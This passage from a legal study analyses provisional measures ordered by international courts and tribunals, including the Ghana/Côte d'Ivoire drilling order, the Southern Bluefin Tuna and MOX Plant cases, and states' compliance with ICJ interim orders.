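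The settlement also shows that in April 2005 the steel piles were still standing on the eastern side of Area D and Singapore still had to build the permanent revetment there. This is consistent with Singapore having kept its promise, though it may have given up little by doing so. Business Recorder reported that month that Singapore was unlikely to revive the project quickly because it lacked sand.

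Work around Pulau Tekong went on for decades. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Reclamation Works at Pulau Tekong* (2025) warned ships that reclamation there would continue until February 2026.

### Why the study ended the dispute, and what could have prevented it

Sharing the strait helped the two countries carry out a joint study. Both border it and send ships through it, and they called it a "shared water body" in their joint statement. Each government had its own data and coast to contribute, and each would be affected by the other's future building. An applicant further away has less to offer a joint study and less influence over the respondent.

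Engineers could also answer the question in a year. A shoreline's effect on the tide depends on the channel's depth, width and flow, which they can measure and model. But Cheong Koon Hean, Singapore's liaison official, said the experts' findings on fishing were not that conclusive because there had been only one trial run. Singapore paid anyway as part of the package. If the whole dispute had been about fish stocks, a year's study might have produced more contested forecasts, like those in the tuna case.

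Singapore had good reasons to cooperate. It could carry on working, and Yeo told parliament that Singapore had not yet finalised the detailed design of the area the experts wanted to change. It paid Malaysia about S$460,000, less than 6 per cent of the S$8 million the two governments spent on the study. Yeo said Singapore had compared the payments with the expense of a full arbitration. A respondent with a finished design, or one whose project the experts wanted abandoned, would have had far more to lose by accepting the report.

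Politics also contributed to the settlement. Koh and Lin doubted that the case would have settled amicably if Mahathir Mohamad had still been Malaysia's prime minister. He left office at the end of October 2003, three weeks after the order, and relations improved while the experts worked. A tribunal cannot arrange such political changes, so the settlement is weaker evidence for ordering an expert study while work continues than it would otherwise be.

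The process the judges ordered could have failed at several points. They named nobody to settle the terms of reference if the governments could not agree, so either side could have stalled while Singapore kept building. The governments then appointed four experts, two from each side, with no fifth member to break a tie. A split along national lines would have left the governments where they started a year earlier, but with more of Area D filled. The experts instead produced a unanimous report, and Koh and Lin thought this made it difficult for either government to refuse to negotiate on the basis of it.

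The experts could only make recommendations. If they had found serious harm and Singapore had disagreed, Malaysia would have had to go to the arbitrators, relying on the tribunal's direction that Singapore not build in harmful ways. Its case would have been much stronger than in 2003, because it could have cited a report that Singapore's appointees had helped write.

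## Stopping new drilling but not existing operations: Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

In the Johor case, Singapore had promised not to take the step that would have been hardest to undo, and the judges built their order around that promise. Twelve years later, Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of ITLOS to halt Ghana's oil operations in a disputed part of the Gulf of Guinea. Ghana asked the judges to reject every request, so the chamber had to decide for itself which work to stop.

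### The disputed triangle and the TEN project

Ghana claimed a sea border along an equidistance line, which stays equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Côte d'Ivoire claimed a line further east. Both lines started where the land border meets the sea, so the disputed area was a long triangle that widened away from the shore.

In its written statement to the chamber, Ghana (2015) argued that both governments had respected the equidistance line for more than forty years. It quoted a 1970 decree in which the Ivorian president described the edge of an oil concession as the border with Ghana. Côte d'Ivoire replied that a concession limit is not a boundary, and that its own contracts called the coordinates only indicative. The final judgment, ITLOS's *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2017), records that Côte d'Ivoire proposed a different line in February 2009 and changed its proposal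 in 2010, 2011 and 2014.

The main project in the triangle was TEN, named after the Tweneboa, Enyenra and Ntomme oil fields. The British company Tullow operated it and also held licences from Côte d'Ivoire. Tullow and its partners had spent about $1 billion on exploration and appraisal by November 2012. They planned to spend another $4 billion before the first oil flowed in mid-2016, and by March 2015 they had spent about half of that. Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Cote d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update April 2015* (2015) put the project at over 55 per cent complete, with all ten wells needed for first oil already drilled.

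### What each state said it would lose

Besides a full halt and a freeze on new permits, Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to keep geological information from being used against Ivorian interests. Côte d'Ivoire argued that it would lose its right to decide when, how and even whether anyone exploited the seabed there if Ghana carried on.

Ghana replied that Côte d'Ivoire wanted to license oil companies in the area itself, not keep it untouched, so its only real loss would be the revenue, minus costs, from oil that Ghana pumped before the judgment. Companies keep detailed records of the oil they recover, so the two governments could work out that amount afterwards.

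A halt would have been very expensive for Ghana. Tullow estimated that a suspension would add $1 billion to $2 billion in costs, and its drilling rig and related services alone cost more than $1.25 million a day. Ghana expected the TEN oil fields to contribute $2.2 billion to the country in 2017, more than its education budget for 2015. It warned that the companies might leave and that half-built equipment would decay. Tullow's share price fell by over 6 per cent in a day when Côte d'Ivoire announced its request.

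Ghana also pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire had not offered to compensate it if the measures turned out to be unjustified.

### Why the judges stopped new wells

The judges found too little evidence of pollution to base the ban on it. Côte d'Ivoire had cited satellite images that it said showed discharges around TEN, and it feared for a protected wetland near the border. Ghana denied the damage and noted that Côte d'Ivoire's own oil fields were closer to the wetland.

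The judges agreed with Ghana that money could make up for lost oil revenue, but found that it could not make up for the permanent changes that drilling makes to the seabed. If the final judgment gave Côte d'Ivoire any part of the triangle, the seabed there would already have been altered.

Ghana's argument that Côte d'Ivoire would have drilled there too is a good one, because a state that plans to drill can hardly object to drilling in itself. The judges' reasoning makes more sense as a way to protect a state's ability to choose how its oil is developed. If a government receives an oil field where another state has already drilled, it can no longer decide where to put those wells, which company should drill them or whether to leave the oil in the ground.

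The judges treated information in a similar way, accepting that a coastal state plausibly has an exclusive right to knowledge of what lies under its seabed, and that losing this exclusivity would be irreversible. Ghana offered to hand over its records at the end of the case if ordered to, which would have given Côte d'Ivoire the data but could not have made them secret again. A government selling exploration licences has a weaker bargaining position if the buyers already know what lies under the seabed.

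This went further than the ICJ had in 1976, when Greece complained about Turkish seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map the rock. The ICJ thought a breach of Greece's exclusive right to such information might be reparable. Ghana cited that decision, but Bankes, a Canadian law professor, notes that the chamber did not mention it.

### Why the judges refused a full halt

The judges also had to protect any rights Ghana might turn out to have. They considered a full suspension an undue burden because stopping work on wells already drilled would risk considerable financial loss for Ghana and its companies. Neglected equipment could also deteriorate and endanger the marine environment.

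The judges treated the two states' financial losses differently. Côte d'Ivoire's lost revenue did not justify a measure because Ghana could repay it, while Ghana's losses counted against ordering a halt. The best defence of this difference is that nobody had undertaken to repay Ghana, although the judges did not give that reason.

The judges also accepted weaker environmental evidence when it favoured Ghana. They rejected Côte d'Ivoire's pollution argument because it had not shown an imminent risk, but they accepted the argument against halting existing operations on the basis that idle equipment "could" cause harm. The difference is easier to accept because they were deciding whether to impose a measure, and a possible side effect is a reason to hesitate.

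### Which work could continue

The chamber unanimously ordered five measures, to last until its final decision:

- Ghana must ensure that no new drilling takes place in the disputed area.
- Ghana must prevent information from past, present or future exploration there from being used to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment, unless the information is already public.
- Ghana must strictly and continuously monitor all the work it carries out or authorises there, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.
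- Both states must take the steps needed to prevent such harm, and cooperate in doing so.
- Both states must continue to cooperate and avoid unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute.

The table shows how these measures applied to particular kinds of work. It draws on the order, Bankes's analysis and the 2017 judgment.

| Activity in the disputed area | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling a well to look for new oil | No | It is new drilling |
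| Drilling a second well to find out how far a known field extends | No, unless work on it began before the order | It is new drilling, even if Ghana had already issued the permit |
| Deepening a well begun before the order | Yes | The chamber treated it in 2017 as ongoing work |
| Completing existing wells and pumping oil from them | Yes | A halt would burden Ghana unduly, and lost revenue is reparable |
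| Seismic surveys | Yes | They involve no drilling, but Ghana must protect the data |
| Granting a new permit | Not expressly banned | The companies could not drill under it, and granting it might aggravate the dispute |

Bankes thought the ban on second wells went too far. Once a company has drilled into a field and found oil, he argued, it is hard to see how another well into the same rock causes irreparable harm. The judges could reply that each well leaves the future owner with less choice, but the additional harm is smaller than that of the first well in an untouched area.

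He was also surprised that the measure on information was so narrow. The judges had accepted that new data in the hands of oil companies could harm Côte d'Ivoire, yet they let Ghana go on authorising surveys and restricted only the use of the results. This would have been hard to supervise because Tullow worked for both governments, and its managers could not forget what they had learned from Ghana when they negotiated with Côte d'Ivoire.

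### How Ghana and the companies applied the order

Tullow and its partner Kosmos said they would wait for Ghana to decide how to implement the order. Development of TEN continued, and oil began to flow in August 2016, about when Tullow had predicted. According to Modern Ghana's *Ghana Doesn't Owe Cote d'Ivoire Any Compensation*, Tullow had drilled 11 wells, and the ban kept it from drilling another 13.

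The eleventh well, Nt07, became the main point of dispute. Tullow had drilled it to a substantial depth before the order and planned to use it to inject water, which maintains production from the reservoir. Between 13 July and 5 August 2015, Tullow drilled nearly 1,400 metres further into the rock. Côte d'Ivoire argued that "new drilling" meant any crushing of rock that was not already under way on 25 April, while Ghana argued that it meant new wells.

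Côte d'Ivoire also complained that Ghana was withholding information. It wrote to Ghana on 27 July 2015 asking for details of the work, and the two sides discussed its questions in Accra that September. Ghana supplied the rest of the information only on 14 October 2016, after the chamber's president had told it to comply.

In 2017 the judges unanimously found that Ghana had not breached the order. They classed the work on Nt07 as ongoing activity on a well already drilled, and held that Ghana had cooperated despite the delay in providing the information.

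The judges' reading of "new drilling" fits the reasons they had given for letting existing work continue, since an abandoned half-finished well would have cost Ghana money and might have decayed. But it fits poorly with their reason for the ban, which was that drilling changes the seabed permanently. Drilling another 1,400 metres of Nt07 did that just as a new well of the same depth would have. If the order had explicitly allowed companies to finish wells they had started, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire would have had much less to argue about.

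Ghana's delay in providing information was harder to excuse. Côte d'Ivoire needed the information to check, while work continued, that Ghana was obeying the order. It waited almost fifteen months for some of it, by which time TEN was already producing oil.

### The judgment of September 2017

The chamber set the border 29 months after its order. It rejected Ghana's argument that the two states had tacitly agreed on a boundary over the decades, drew its own equidistance line, and found no reason to adjust it. All of Ghana's oil activities turned out to be on Ghana's side. The order had therefore barred Ghana from drilling new wells in its own seabed for those 29 months, and Ghana received no compensation for the delay.

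Côte d'Ivoire had also claimed that Ghana violated its rights by working in the triangle before the judgment. The judges rejected this claim. They reasoned that where two states' claims overlap, each has an entitlement to the seabed until a judgment gives one of them priority. A state therefore does not violate its neighbour's rights by working there before the judgment, even if the neighbour is later awarded the area, provided that both claims are made in good faith.

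The 2017 rule undermines part of the 2015 order, in which the judges left oil revenue unprotected because Côte d'Ivoire could be compensated for it later. If the border had put TEN on the Ivorian side, Ghana's pumping would not have been a violation under the 2017 rule, so Côte d'Ivoire would probably have had no claim to damages. Its best hope would have been to negotiate a share, since Ghana had told the chamber in 2015 that the two states could agree on how to settle accounts. A future applicant in Côte d'Ivoire's position could use the rule to argue that lost revenue is irreparable after all.

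### Whether the order rewarded the state that started first

Because the judges protected work already under way, a government that expects a lawsuit has a reason to drill before anyone files one. The spending on TEN supports this concern. Tullow and its partners had invested $630 million in the project when Côte d'Ivoire wrote to the oil companies in September 2011 to object to their work. By March 2015 they had spent about $3 billion, nearly four-fifths of it after the warning. The companies had therefore knowingly risked most of the losses that persuaded the judges not to order a halt.

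Ghana argued that Côte d'Ivoire could easily have pursued its complaints earlier. But UNCLOS allows a state to exclude boundary disputes from compulsory settlement, and Ghana had done so in December 2009. It withdrew the exclusion only in September 2014, when it brought its own case. For most of the time the companies were investing in TEN, Côte d'Ivoire therefore could not force the boundary dispute before judges who could order a halt.

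A government could deliberately do the same, excluding boundary disputes while its companies build and then asking the court to respect their investment. Nothing shows that Ghana planned this. It was operating up to a line that Ivorian oil concessions had also followed for decades. In 2017 the judges found no bad faith in its negotiations or its use of the exclusion, but said it would have been preferable for Ghana to suspend its activities earlier, when Côte d'Ivoire asked.

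The order also gave an advantage to Côte d'Ivoire, the later claimant. Ghana now needed Côte d'Ivoire's agreement to drill any new well in the triangle, and Bankes expected Ghana's licensees to press Ghana for a deal. Ghana had warned that any coastal state could announce a new boundary across a neighbour's oil field and ask a court to freeze activity there. The warning was reasonable, because Côte d'Ivoire had changed its proposed line three times in five years.

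The judges could have reduced the advantage of starting first by protecting only the work that existed when the dispute became known. In 2011 that would have been fair, because a halt would have stranded a fifth as much as in 2015. By 2015 the same rule would have closed a half-built project. A cheaper option was to order Ghana to pay the disputed revenue into a separate account until the judgment. Côte d'Ivoire had not asked for this, but the judges could order measures that it had not requested. The order would have strained Ghana's finances. Hogan and Bigg (2015), in *Ghana Can Continue Production in Ivory Coast Oil Dispute*, reported that the government needed the revenue while it tried to stabilise the economy with help from the International Monetary Fund. But TEN would have gone ahead, and Côte d'Ivoire would have had money to collect if it had won.

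## What happens to the measures when jurisdiction fails

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had agreed to let the special chamber decide their boundary, so its interim order did not depend on a disputed claim to jurisdiction. Jurisdiction was disputed in the tuna and MOX cases, where ITLOS ordered measures after a preliminary look at the question and the arbitrators then had to examine it fully. The tuna arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the measures. The MOX arbitrators never finally decided whether they had jurisdiction, and an order meant to cover about two months lasted six and a half years.

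### The tuna award of 4 August 2000

Stephen Schwebel, who had just left the ICJ after three years as its president, chaired the five-member tribunal in the tuna case. Japan had appointed Chusei Yamada, and the applicants had appointed Sir Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge. The other two members were Florentino Feliciano of the Philippines and Per Tresselt of Norway.

Japan argued that there was nothing left to decide because it now accepted the 1,500-tonne limit on its experimental catch that Australia had proposed in 1999. The arbitrators rejected this argument because the governments still disagreed about how to design the experiment.

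The arbitrators agreed with ITLOS that the dispute arose under UNCLOS as well as the 1993 tuna convention. But they saw it as a single dispute under both treaties, and thought it artificial to separate the UNCLOS part. Japan's objection therefore depended on how the two treaties' rules on settling disputes interacted.

Under Article 281 of UNCLOS, states that have agreed to settle a dispute by a peaceful means of their own choice can use the convention's compulsory procedures only if that means has produced no settlement and their agreement "does not exclude any further procedure". Article 16 of the 1993 convention requires its members to consult each other about a dispute. If that fails, the dispute can go to the ICJ or to arbitration only with the consent of every party in each case. Without that consent, the members must keep looking for a peaceful solution.

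Nobody disputed that the talks had failed, so the case depended on whether article 16 excluded further procedures. It does not do so expressly, but four arbitrators held that this was not decisive. They reasoned that the parties did not want compulsory proceedings, because the clause requires every party's consent and otherwise requires them to keep talking. They added that many other treaties contain similar clauses, which would have little effect if a member could avoid them by suing under UNCLOS. They left open the possibility that UNCLOS alone might give a tribunal jurisdiction if a party's conduct were egregious enough and its consequences grave enough.

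Keith disagreed, noting that Article 16 covers disputes about the 1993 convention and does not mention UNCLOS. He thought the duties under the two treaties existed side by side, and that states needed much clearer words to opt out of compulsory settlement, a central part of UNCLOS.

Keith's reading has since gained support. In 2015 the arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea cited his opinion when they held that article 281 requires a clear statement of exclusion. His reading also fits the text better, since the majority treated a requirement of consent under one treaty as a refusal of consent under another. If he was right, ITLOS predicted the law correctly in 1999 and misjudged only how the majority would read it.

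### Revocation from the date of the award

All five arbitrators, including Keith, voted to revoke the ITLOS measures from the day they signed the award, rather than declare them invalid from the start. They wrote that revocation "does not mean that the Parties may disregard the effects of that Order" or their own decisions made in conformity with it.

Provisional measures ordered by the ICJ lapse if the court later finds that it has no jurisdiction. In July 1951 it ordered measures in Britain's case against Iran over the nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. A year later it found that it had no jurisdiction and held that the measures lapsed with that judgment.

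The date matters because, if a finding of no jurisdiction cancelled an order from the beginning, a respondent confident of its objections could ignore the order and wait for the tribunal to excuse it. Under the arbitrators' approach, Japan would still have been in breach if it had exceeded its limit in December 1999, although there might have been no court with the power to hear the complaint.

### The fishery after the award

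The award left the fishery without a binding limit, since the commission had not agreed on one since 1997. The three governments resumed negotiations in the commission and agreed on a joint research programme. South Korea joined the commission in 2001, and Taiwan's fleet joined the quota system the following year.

In October 2003 the commission's members agreed national limits for the first time in six years. Japan, Australia and New Zealand received the same figures ITLOS had imposed. The match is weak evidence of the tribunal's influence, because ITLOS had taken those figures from the commission. South Korea and Taiwan received 1,140 tonnes each, which brought the total for all five to 14,030 tonnes.

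Three years later it became clear that boats had been catching more than the limits allowed. Independent reviewers compared Japan's reported catches with the amount of tuna sold in its markets and found far more fish than Japan had declared. One widely cited estimate put the unreported catch at about 178,000 tonnes over twenty years, an average of nearly 9,000 tonnes a year. That is more than four times the experimental catch that led to the lawsuit. Japan disputed the estimates but admitted exceeding its 2005 quota by roughly 1,800 tonnes. The commission cut Japan's quota to 3,000 tonnes a year from 2007.

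This discovery also casts doubt on both sides' forecasts in the 1999 scientific dispute. The forecasts relied on commercial catch records, which were badly wrong if the estimates are even roughly right. In that case, a tribunal that had chosen either forecast would have relied on bad data. ITLOS relied instead on the agreed fact that the stock was depleted, and that has held up.

By 2009 the stock had not recovered as Japan expected. The commission's scientists estimated the breeding stock that year at about 5 per cent of its original size, and the members cut the total catch to an average of 9,449 tonnes a year for the next two years. In 2011 they adopted a formula that sets the limit from survey and catch data. By 2023, on a slightly different measure, the scientists put the stock at about 23 per cent of its unfished level. The limit for 2024 to 2026 is 20,647 tonnes a year, well above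 the total that ITLOS froze in 1999.

### The MOX arbitration stops

The MOX arbitrators took office in February 2002 with Thomas Mensah, who had voted for the ITLOS order two months earlier, as their president. They opened hearings in The Hague on 10 June 2003 and suspended them three days later, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Hearings suspended; Ireland requests provisional measures* (2003).

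European law put the arbitrators' jurisdiction in doubt. Ireland and the United Kingdom both belonged to the European Community, which had itself joined UNCLOS. If the member states had transferred the relevant powers to the Community, the European Court of Justice might be the only court that could hear the case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 3* (2003) records that the arbitrators learned only five days before the hearing that the European Commission was considering legal action. Both governments denied that the European Court had exclusive power over the whole of UNCLOS, but they accepted that the arbitrators would have no jurisdiction if it did.

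The arbitrators distinguished three levels of confidence:

- To order provisional measures, they needed only prima facie jurisdiction, which they found.
- To hear argument on the merits, they had to be free of "substantial doubts" about their jurisdiction, and they were not.
- To give a final decision, they had to be certain.

The arbitrators in the MOX Plant case could bind both governments even though they thought it improper to hear the case. On 24 June 2003 they suspended the case until 1 December at the latest and affirmed the ITLOS measure.

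The tribunal had also invited requests for further measures, and Ireland made several. Ireland asked that no liquid waste from the MOX plant reach the Irish Sea and that discharges from the THORP reprocessing plant be held at 2002 levels. It requested monthly data on discharges, daily reports on the ships carrying radioactive material, and the results of security reviews since September 2001. It also asked that the United Kingdom do nothing that might defeat a future environmental assessment.

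Unlike ITLOS in 2001, the arbitrators could consider the whole period until their final decision, a period the suspension had just lengthened. Ireland still lost on discharges. Its Attorney General had accepted that discharges from the MOX plant were "not of a significant magnitude", and the arbitrators held that Ireland had not shown serious harm to the sea or an urgent risk of irreparable harm to its rights. This suggests that the short period ITLOS could consider was not the only weakness in Ireland's 2001 request.

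The arbitrators refused the request about assessment partly because it did not make clear what the United Kingdom had to do. On cooperation they made no further order, since the ITLOS measure still applied, but they recommended that the governments review how they notified and consulted each other, as the United Kingdom had already offered to do. The Irish Times' *Ireland and UK both claim win on Sellafield* reported that both governments presented the outcome as a success.

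### Commission v Ireland

The suspension continued past 1 December 2003, the latest end date that the Irish environment minister gave parliament on 16 October (Oireachtas, 2003). On 15 October the European Commission had decided to take Ireland to the European Court, and Ireland then asked the arbitrators to wait for that court's judgment. They agreed in *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 4* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003), which kept the ITLOS measure in force and required compliance reports every six months.

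The United Kingdom joined the European case on the Commission's side. On 30 May 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland. According to the summary of *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), Community legislation already covered most of the subjects in the UNCLOS articles on which Ireland relied, and the Community had made those articles part of its own law by joining UNCLOS. Its member states had promised in the Community treaty not to take disputes about that law anywhere else. The court therefore held that Ireland had broken this promise by starting the arbitration, and that it had also failed in its duty to inform and consult the Community institutions first.

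The European Court also considered article 282 of UNCLOS, the rule on other binding procedures that the United Kingdom had raised in 2001. ITLOS had answered that those procedures covered disputes about other treaties. That answer does not hold under the European Court's reasoning, because if UNCLOS is itself part of Community law, a dispute about UNCLOS is also a dispute about Community law, and the Community's own procedure takes precedence. ITLOS could hardly have settled this point in the 24 days it took to decide Ireland's request.

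Ireland withdrew its claim on 15 February 2007, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 6* (2008) formally ended the case on 6 June 2008. The arbitrators neither ruled that they lacked jurisdiction nor revoked the ITLOS measure, which ended with the proceedings. No tribunal decided whether the United Kingdom had breached UNCLOS.

The harm caused by such a delay depends on what the interim order requires. A duty to consult could last from 2001 to 2008 without much harm to anyone. If ITLOS had suspended the plant's operation and the arbitrators had affirmed that order, the plant might have stayed shut for years with no court able to hear the merits. The United Kingdom could have asked the arbitrators to lift the suspension because circumstances had changed, but they might have been reluctant while the underlying complaint remained undecided. In 2003 the United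 Kingdom argued that Ireland's new requests would close the plant for months, and that both it and the plant's operator would suffer serious prejudice if Ireland then lost.

### Who pays for an order that falls

A state that complies with provisional measures normally bears any resulting loss itself. UNCLOS does not require an applicant to compensate the respondent when a tribunal revokes the measures, and the arbitrators in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case awarded Japan nothing. In the MOX case, after the two governments exchanged letters about costs from July 2007 to January 2008, the arbitrators left each to pay its own and split the tribunal's expenses equally. That decision covered only litigation costs, not any loss from complying.

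Japan's loss was probably small relative to its economy, but it mattered to its fleet. The order made Japan count about 2,000 tonnes of experimental fish against its 1999 quota. If Japan had kept to the same months the next year, most of that experimental season would also have passed before the arbitrators revoked the limits. The applicants valued 2,000 tonnes at $30 million to $50 million, which puts the two seasons together at $60 million to $100 million in sales, before fishing costs. The true loss was smaller if Japan could catch some of those fish later, but the 2003 agreement gave it only its old quota, with nothing extra for the catch it had forgone.

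Other systems make the applicant carry more of this risk. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires national courts to have the power to order compensation when they revoke provisional measures. Under the 2010 arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for commercial law, a party who obtained an interim measure may be liable for the damage the measure caused, but only if the tribunal later decides that it should not have granted the measure "in the circumstances then prevailing". Japan might not have recovered damages even under that rule, because a first look in August 1999 reasonably supported jurisdiction.

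In the Great Belt case, Denmark asked the ICJ to make Finland promise compensation if Finland obtained provisional measures and then lost the case. The court refused the measures, so it did not have to decide on Denmark's request.

Compensation would be hardest to obtain in a case like Japan's. An arbitral tribunal that finds it has no jurisdiction over a dispute has no obvious power to award damages arising from it, and ITLOS's role is over by then. The applicant would therefore need to promise compensation at the start, and the order would need to name the court that could enforce the promise. But making the promise compulsory would deter poorer states, as well as states that sue to protect the high seas and gain little money from winning. English courts take account of a similar problem in some environmental cases. A sensible rule would let judges ask for the promise when a measure is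 expensive, such as a halt to construction, and drop it for duties to consult or share data.

### Whether the order restrained Japan without authority

Japan could fairly say that ITLOS had bound it in a case that no tribunal had the power to decide. In 1993 Japan had agreed that a tuna dispute would go to court only with its consent, and on the majority's reading of article 16 the applicants deprived it of that protection.

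ITLOS had the authority to order the measures. Japan accepted article 290 when it joined UNCLOS in 1996, and that article requires only a preliminary finding of jurisdiction.

The arbitrators thought the order had been useful. They wrote that it had suspended Japan's experiment and affected the parties' outlook and conduct, and that the governments had become more flexible. Japan's offer of 1,500 tonnes, down from the 2,000 tonnes it had insisted on in 1999, gives this some support. But the arbitrators were urging the parties to settle, so they had reason to describe the proceedings generously. The governments took another three years to agree on quotas, and the market review later suggested that the official catch had been the smaller part of the problem.

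The ITLOS order had little measurable benefit for the fish, but it kept the dispute from getting worse while the arbitrators considered Japan's objection to jurisdiction. That justified imposing limits that Japan had accepted in earlier years. It would not have justified closing Japan's fishery, or any other measure that would cause the respondent permanent losses, when ITLOS had formed its view of jurisdiction within a month.

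## Whether states comply with interim orders

Neither the ICJ nor ITLOS has police or can fine a state that disobeys an interim order. Both rely on the parties to report their own conduct, and the court that decides the merits can declare a breach in its final judgment, often years later. Some governments have obeyed orders that were expensive to carry out, while others have ignored orders from the first day.

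### Reports and monitoring

Whenever ITLOS orders provisional measures, Article 95 of its Rules, in the version published by ITLOS (2021), requires each party, including the applicant, to inform the tribunal as soon as possible about its compliance. Each party must start with a report on the steps it has taken or plans to take, and the tribunal can then ask for more information.

The ICJ can choose whether to request reports. In 2020 it told Myanmar to report every six months on how it was protecting the Rohingya. It did not require regular reports from Russia when it ordered Russia to stop its military operations in Ukraine in 2022. Gapsa (2022) found this surprising and suggested that the judges may have expected Russia to disobey.

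Since December 2020 the ICJ has also been able to appoint a committee of three judges to monitor an order. Beamguard writes in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* that the committee reports periodically to the full court, which can then decide whether to order further measures. The committee has no inspectors and depends mainly on what the parties send it.

Until recently, the public could read hardly any of the reports states submit on their compliance with interim orders. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) describes a change to the ICJ's Rules, in force since 2 February 2026, that requires the court to publish these reports "as soon as possible" unless a party objects and the judges agree to withhold them. The court had already published twelve reports from Myanmar in January 2026, almost 1,600 pages, with the Gambia's comments on each. ITLOS has put reports online in several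 recent cases.

*The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026) warns that publishing governments' reports may change what they write in them. Governments may use the reports to argue their case to the public, and the new rule gives the other party no express right to reply. Some may prefer not to report at all. That has not happened at the ICJ so far, as Völkerrechtsblog puts compliance with the court's reporting duties at 100 per cent. But the blog also lists Myanmar, which filed all its reports, among the states that disobeyed the substance of their orders.

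### What can follow a breach

In LaGrand, the ICJ held that if it has jurisdiction over a case, it can decide whether a party disobeyed its interim order. That ruling can take years. In January 2024 the court found that Russia had breached an order made in Ukraine's favour in April 2017. Open Legal Blog Archive notes that it is unclear whether the ICJ can rule on a breach if it turns out to have no jurisdiction over the case. A respondent that expects to win on jurisdiction may therefore see little legal risk in disobeying.

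Article 94 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to enforce the ICJ's judgments, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers interim orders. On 29 May 2024, South Africa sent the Council a 120-page dossier on Israel's conduct in Gaza and asked it to act, according to Verfassungsblog's *Giving Covenants Swords* (2024). ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde has written that the Council will not enforce a judgment, "much less provisional measures", unless the breach is very serious. Each of the five permanent members can also veto any action, including action against itself. UNCLOS has no equivalent of article 94.

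Other governments and the respondent's own public apply most of the pressure to comply. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, argues that an order gives allies, parliaments and national courts a legal reason to press the respondent. He acknowledges that such pressure failed to stop Russia's war, but expects it to work better on states that depend on allies and care about their reputation.

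### Iceland's fishing zone, 1972

In 1972 Iceland announced that from 1 September it would extend its fishing limit from 12 to 50 nautical miles and keep foreign boats out. It had agreed with Britain and West Germany in 1961 that they could challenge any such extension at the ICJ, and both sued. Iceland replied that the 1961 agreements were no longer in force and refused to take part in the case.

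On 17 August 1972 the judges made nearly identical orders in the two cases, each by 14 votes to 1. The orders barred Iceland from enforcing the new zone against British or West German boats beyond 12 miles. In return, the judges capped annual catches around Iceland at 170,000 tonnes for Britain and 119,000 for West Germany, using recent catches as a guide. The limits therefore applied to the states that had asked for the orders, and protected the fish that Iceland wanted to conserve.

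Iceland said that the International Court of Justice's 1972 orders did not bind it, and began enforcing its 50-mile fishing zone on 1 September. Its coastguard cut the cables of trawlers' nets with a device towed behind its ships, and in May 1973 Britain sent warships to protect its fleet. In July the court confirmed that the measures would apply until the final judgment, but Iceland still did not comply.

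Iceland gained from disobeying the court's interim orders, because in November 1973 Britain accepted an interim agreement limiting its boats' catch to about 130,000 tonnes a year, 40,000 less than the court had allowed. In July 1974 the judges held that Iceland could not exclude British or West German boats on its own authority, but they did not rule on whether it had disobeyed the interim orders. They also rejected West Germany's compensation claim because it did not give enough detail about each incident.

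The orders also asked Britain and West Germany to say how they were controlling their catches. The court printed the compliance reports with the case correspondence in 1975 and, according to Völkerrechtsblog, published no other such reports until 2026.

### French nuclear tests, 1973

France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Mururoa, in the South Pacific, since 1966. When Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973, France replied that the ICJ plainly had no jurisdiction, partly because France had excluded national defence when it accepted the court's jurisdiction. It did not attend the hearings. On 22 June the court ordered provisional measures by 8 votes to 6.

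France said that the fallout reaching Australia was infinitesimal and harmless. The judges had reports from a United Nations scientific committee showing that atmospheric tests had spread measurable radioactive material around the world, but they did not try to decide how dangerous it was. They told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory. Because such fallout would breach the order whether or not it hurt anyone, Australia could check compliance by sampling its own air and rain.

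France resumed testing four weeks after the court's order, with one series in July and August 1973 and another between June and September 1974. New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister on board to witness the first explosion. Australia told the court that it had detected fallout from the tests and that France was breaching the order.

In 1974 the French government announced that it would move its tests underground. That December the judges held, by 9 votes to 6, that these public statements bound France and left them nothing to decide. They never ruled on the breach. France, which had openly ignored the court's order, kept its promise and made no more atmospheric tests. The order added to the diplomatic pressure on France, but France was already preparing to test underground, so nobody can say how much difference the order made.

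### Nicaragua's channels in the San Juan wetland, 2011 and 2013

Nicaragua, unlike Iceland and France, took part in its case. It and Costa Rica claimed the same three square kilometres or so of wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River, where Nicaragua had cut a channel in 2010. At the hearing, Nicaragua said that the work was finished and that it had no troops in the area and did not intend to send any. On 8 March 2011 the ICJ ordered both states to keep civilian, police and security personnel out of the area. Only Costa Rica could send environmental staff, after consulting the secretariat of the wetlands treaty.

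In September 2013 Costa Rica found two new channels on satellite images and went back to the court. Nicaragua said that Edén Pastora, the official in charge of its dredging, had exceeded his instructions. The judges did not accept this as an excuse. They were particularly worried about a trench that ran from one channel across the beach towards the sea, because the river might have changed course if the trench had reached the water.

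The second order, of 22 November 2013, was much more specific. Nicaragua had two weeks to fill the trench and one more week to send the court a report with photographs. It also had to remove its personnel and keep private Nicaraguan citizens out. Both states had to report every three months.

The final judgment, on 16 December 2015, gave the wetland to Costa Rica. The judges found unanimously that Nicaragua had breached the 2011 order by digging the two channels and stationing soldiers in the area. Nicaragua had already admitted that the digging was a breach. Costa Rica also accused Nicaragua of violating the 2013 order, but the judges did not find a breach of it. Because the 2013 order set a definite task and a deadline, this is some evidence that such orders are more effective.

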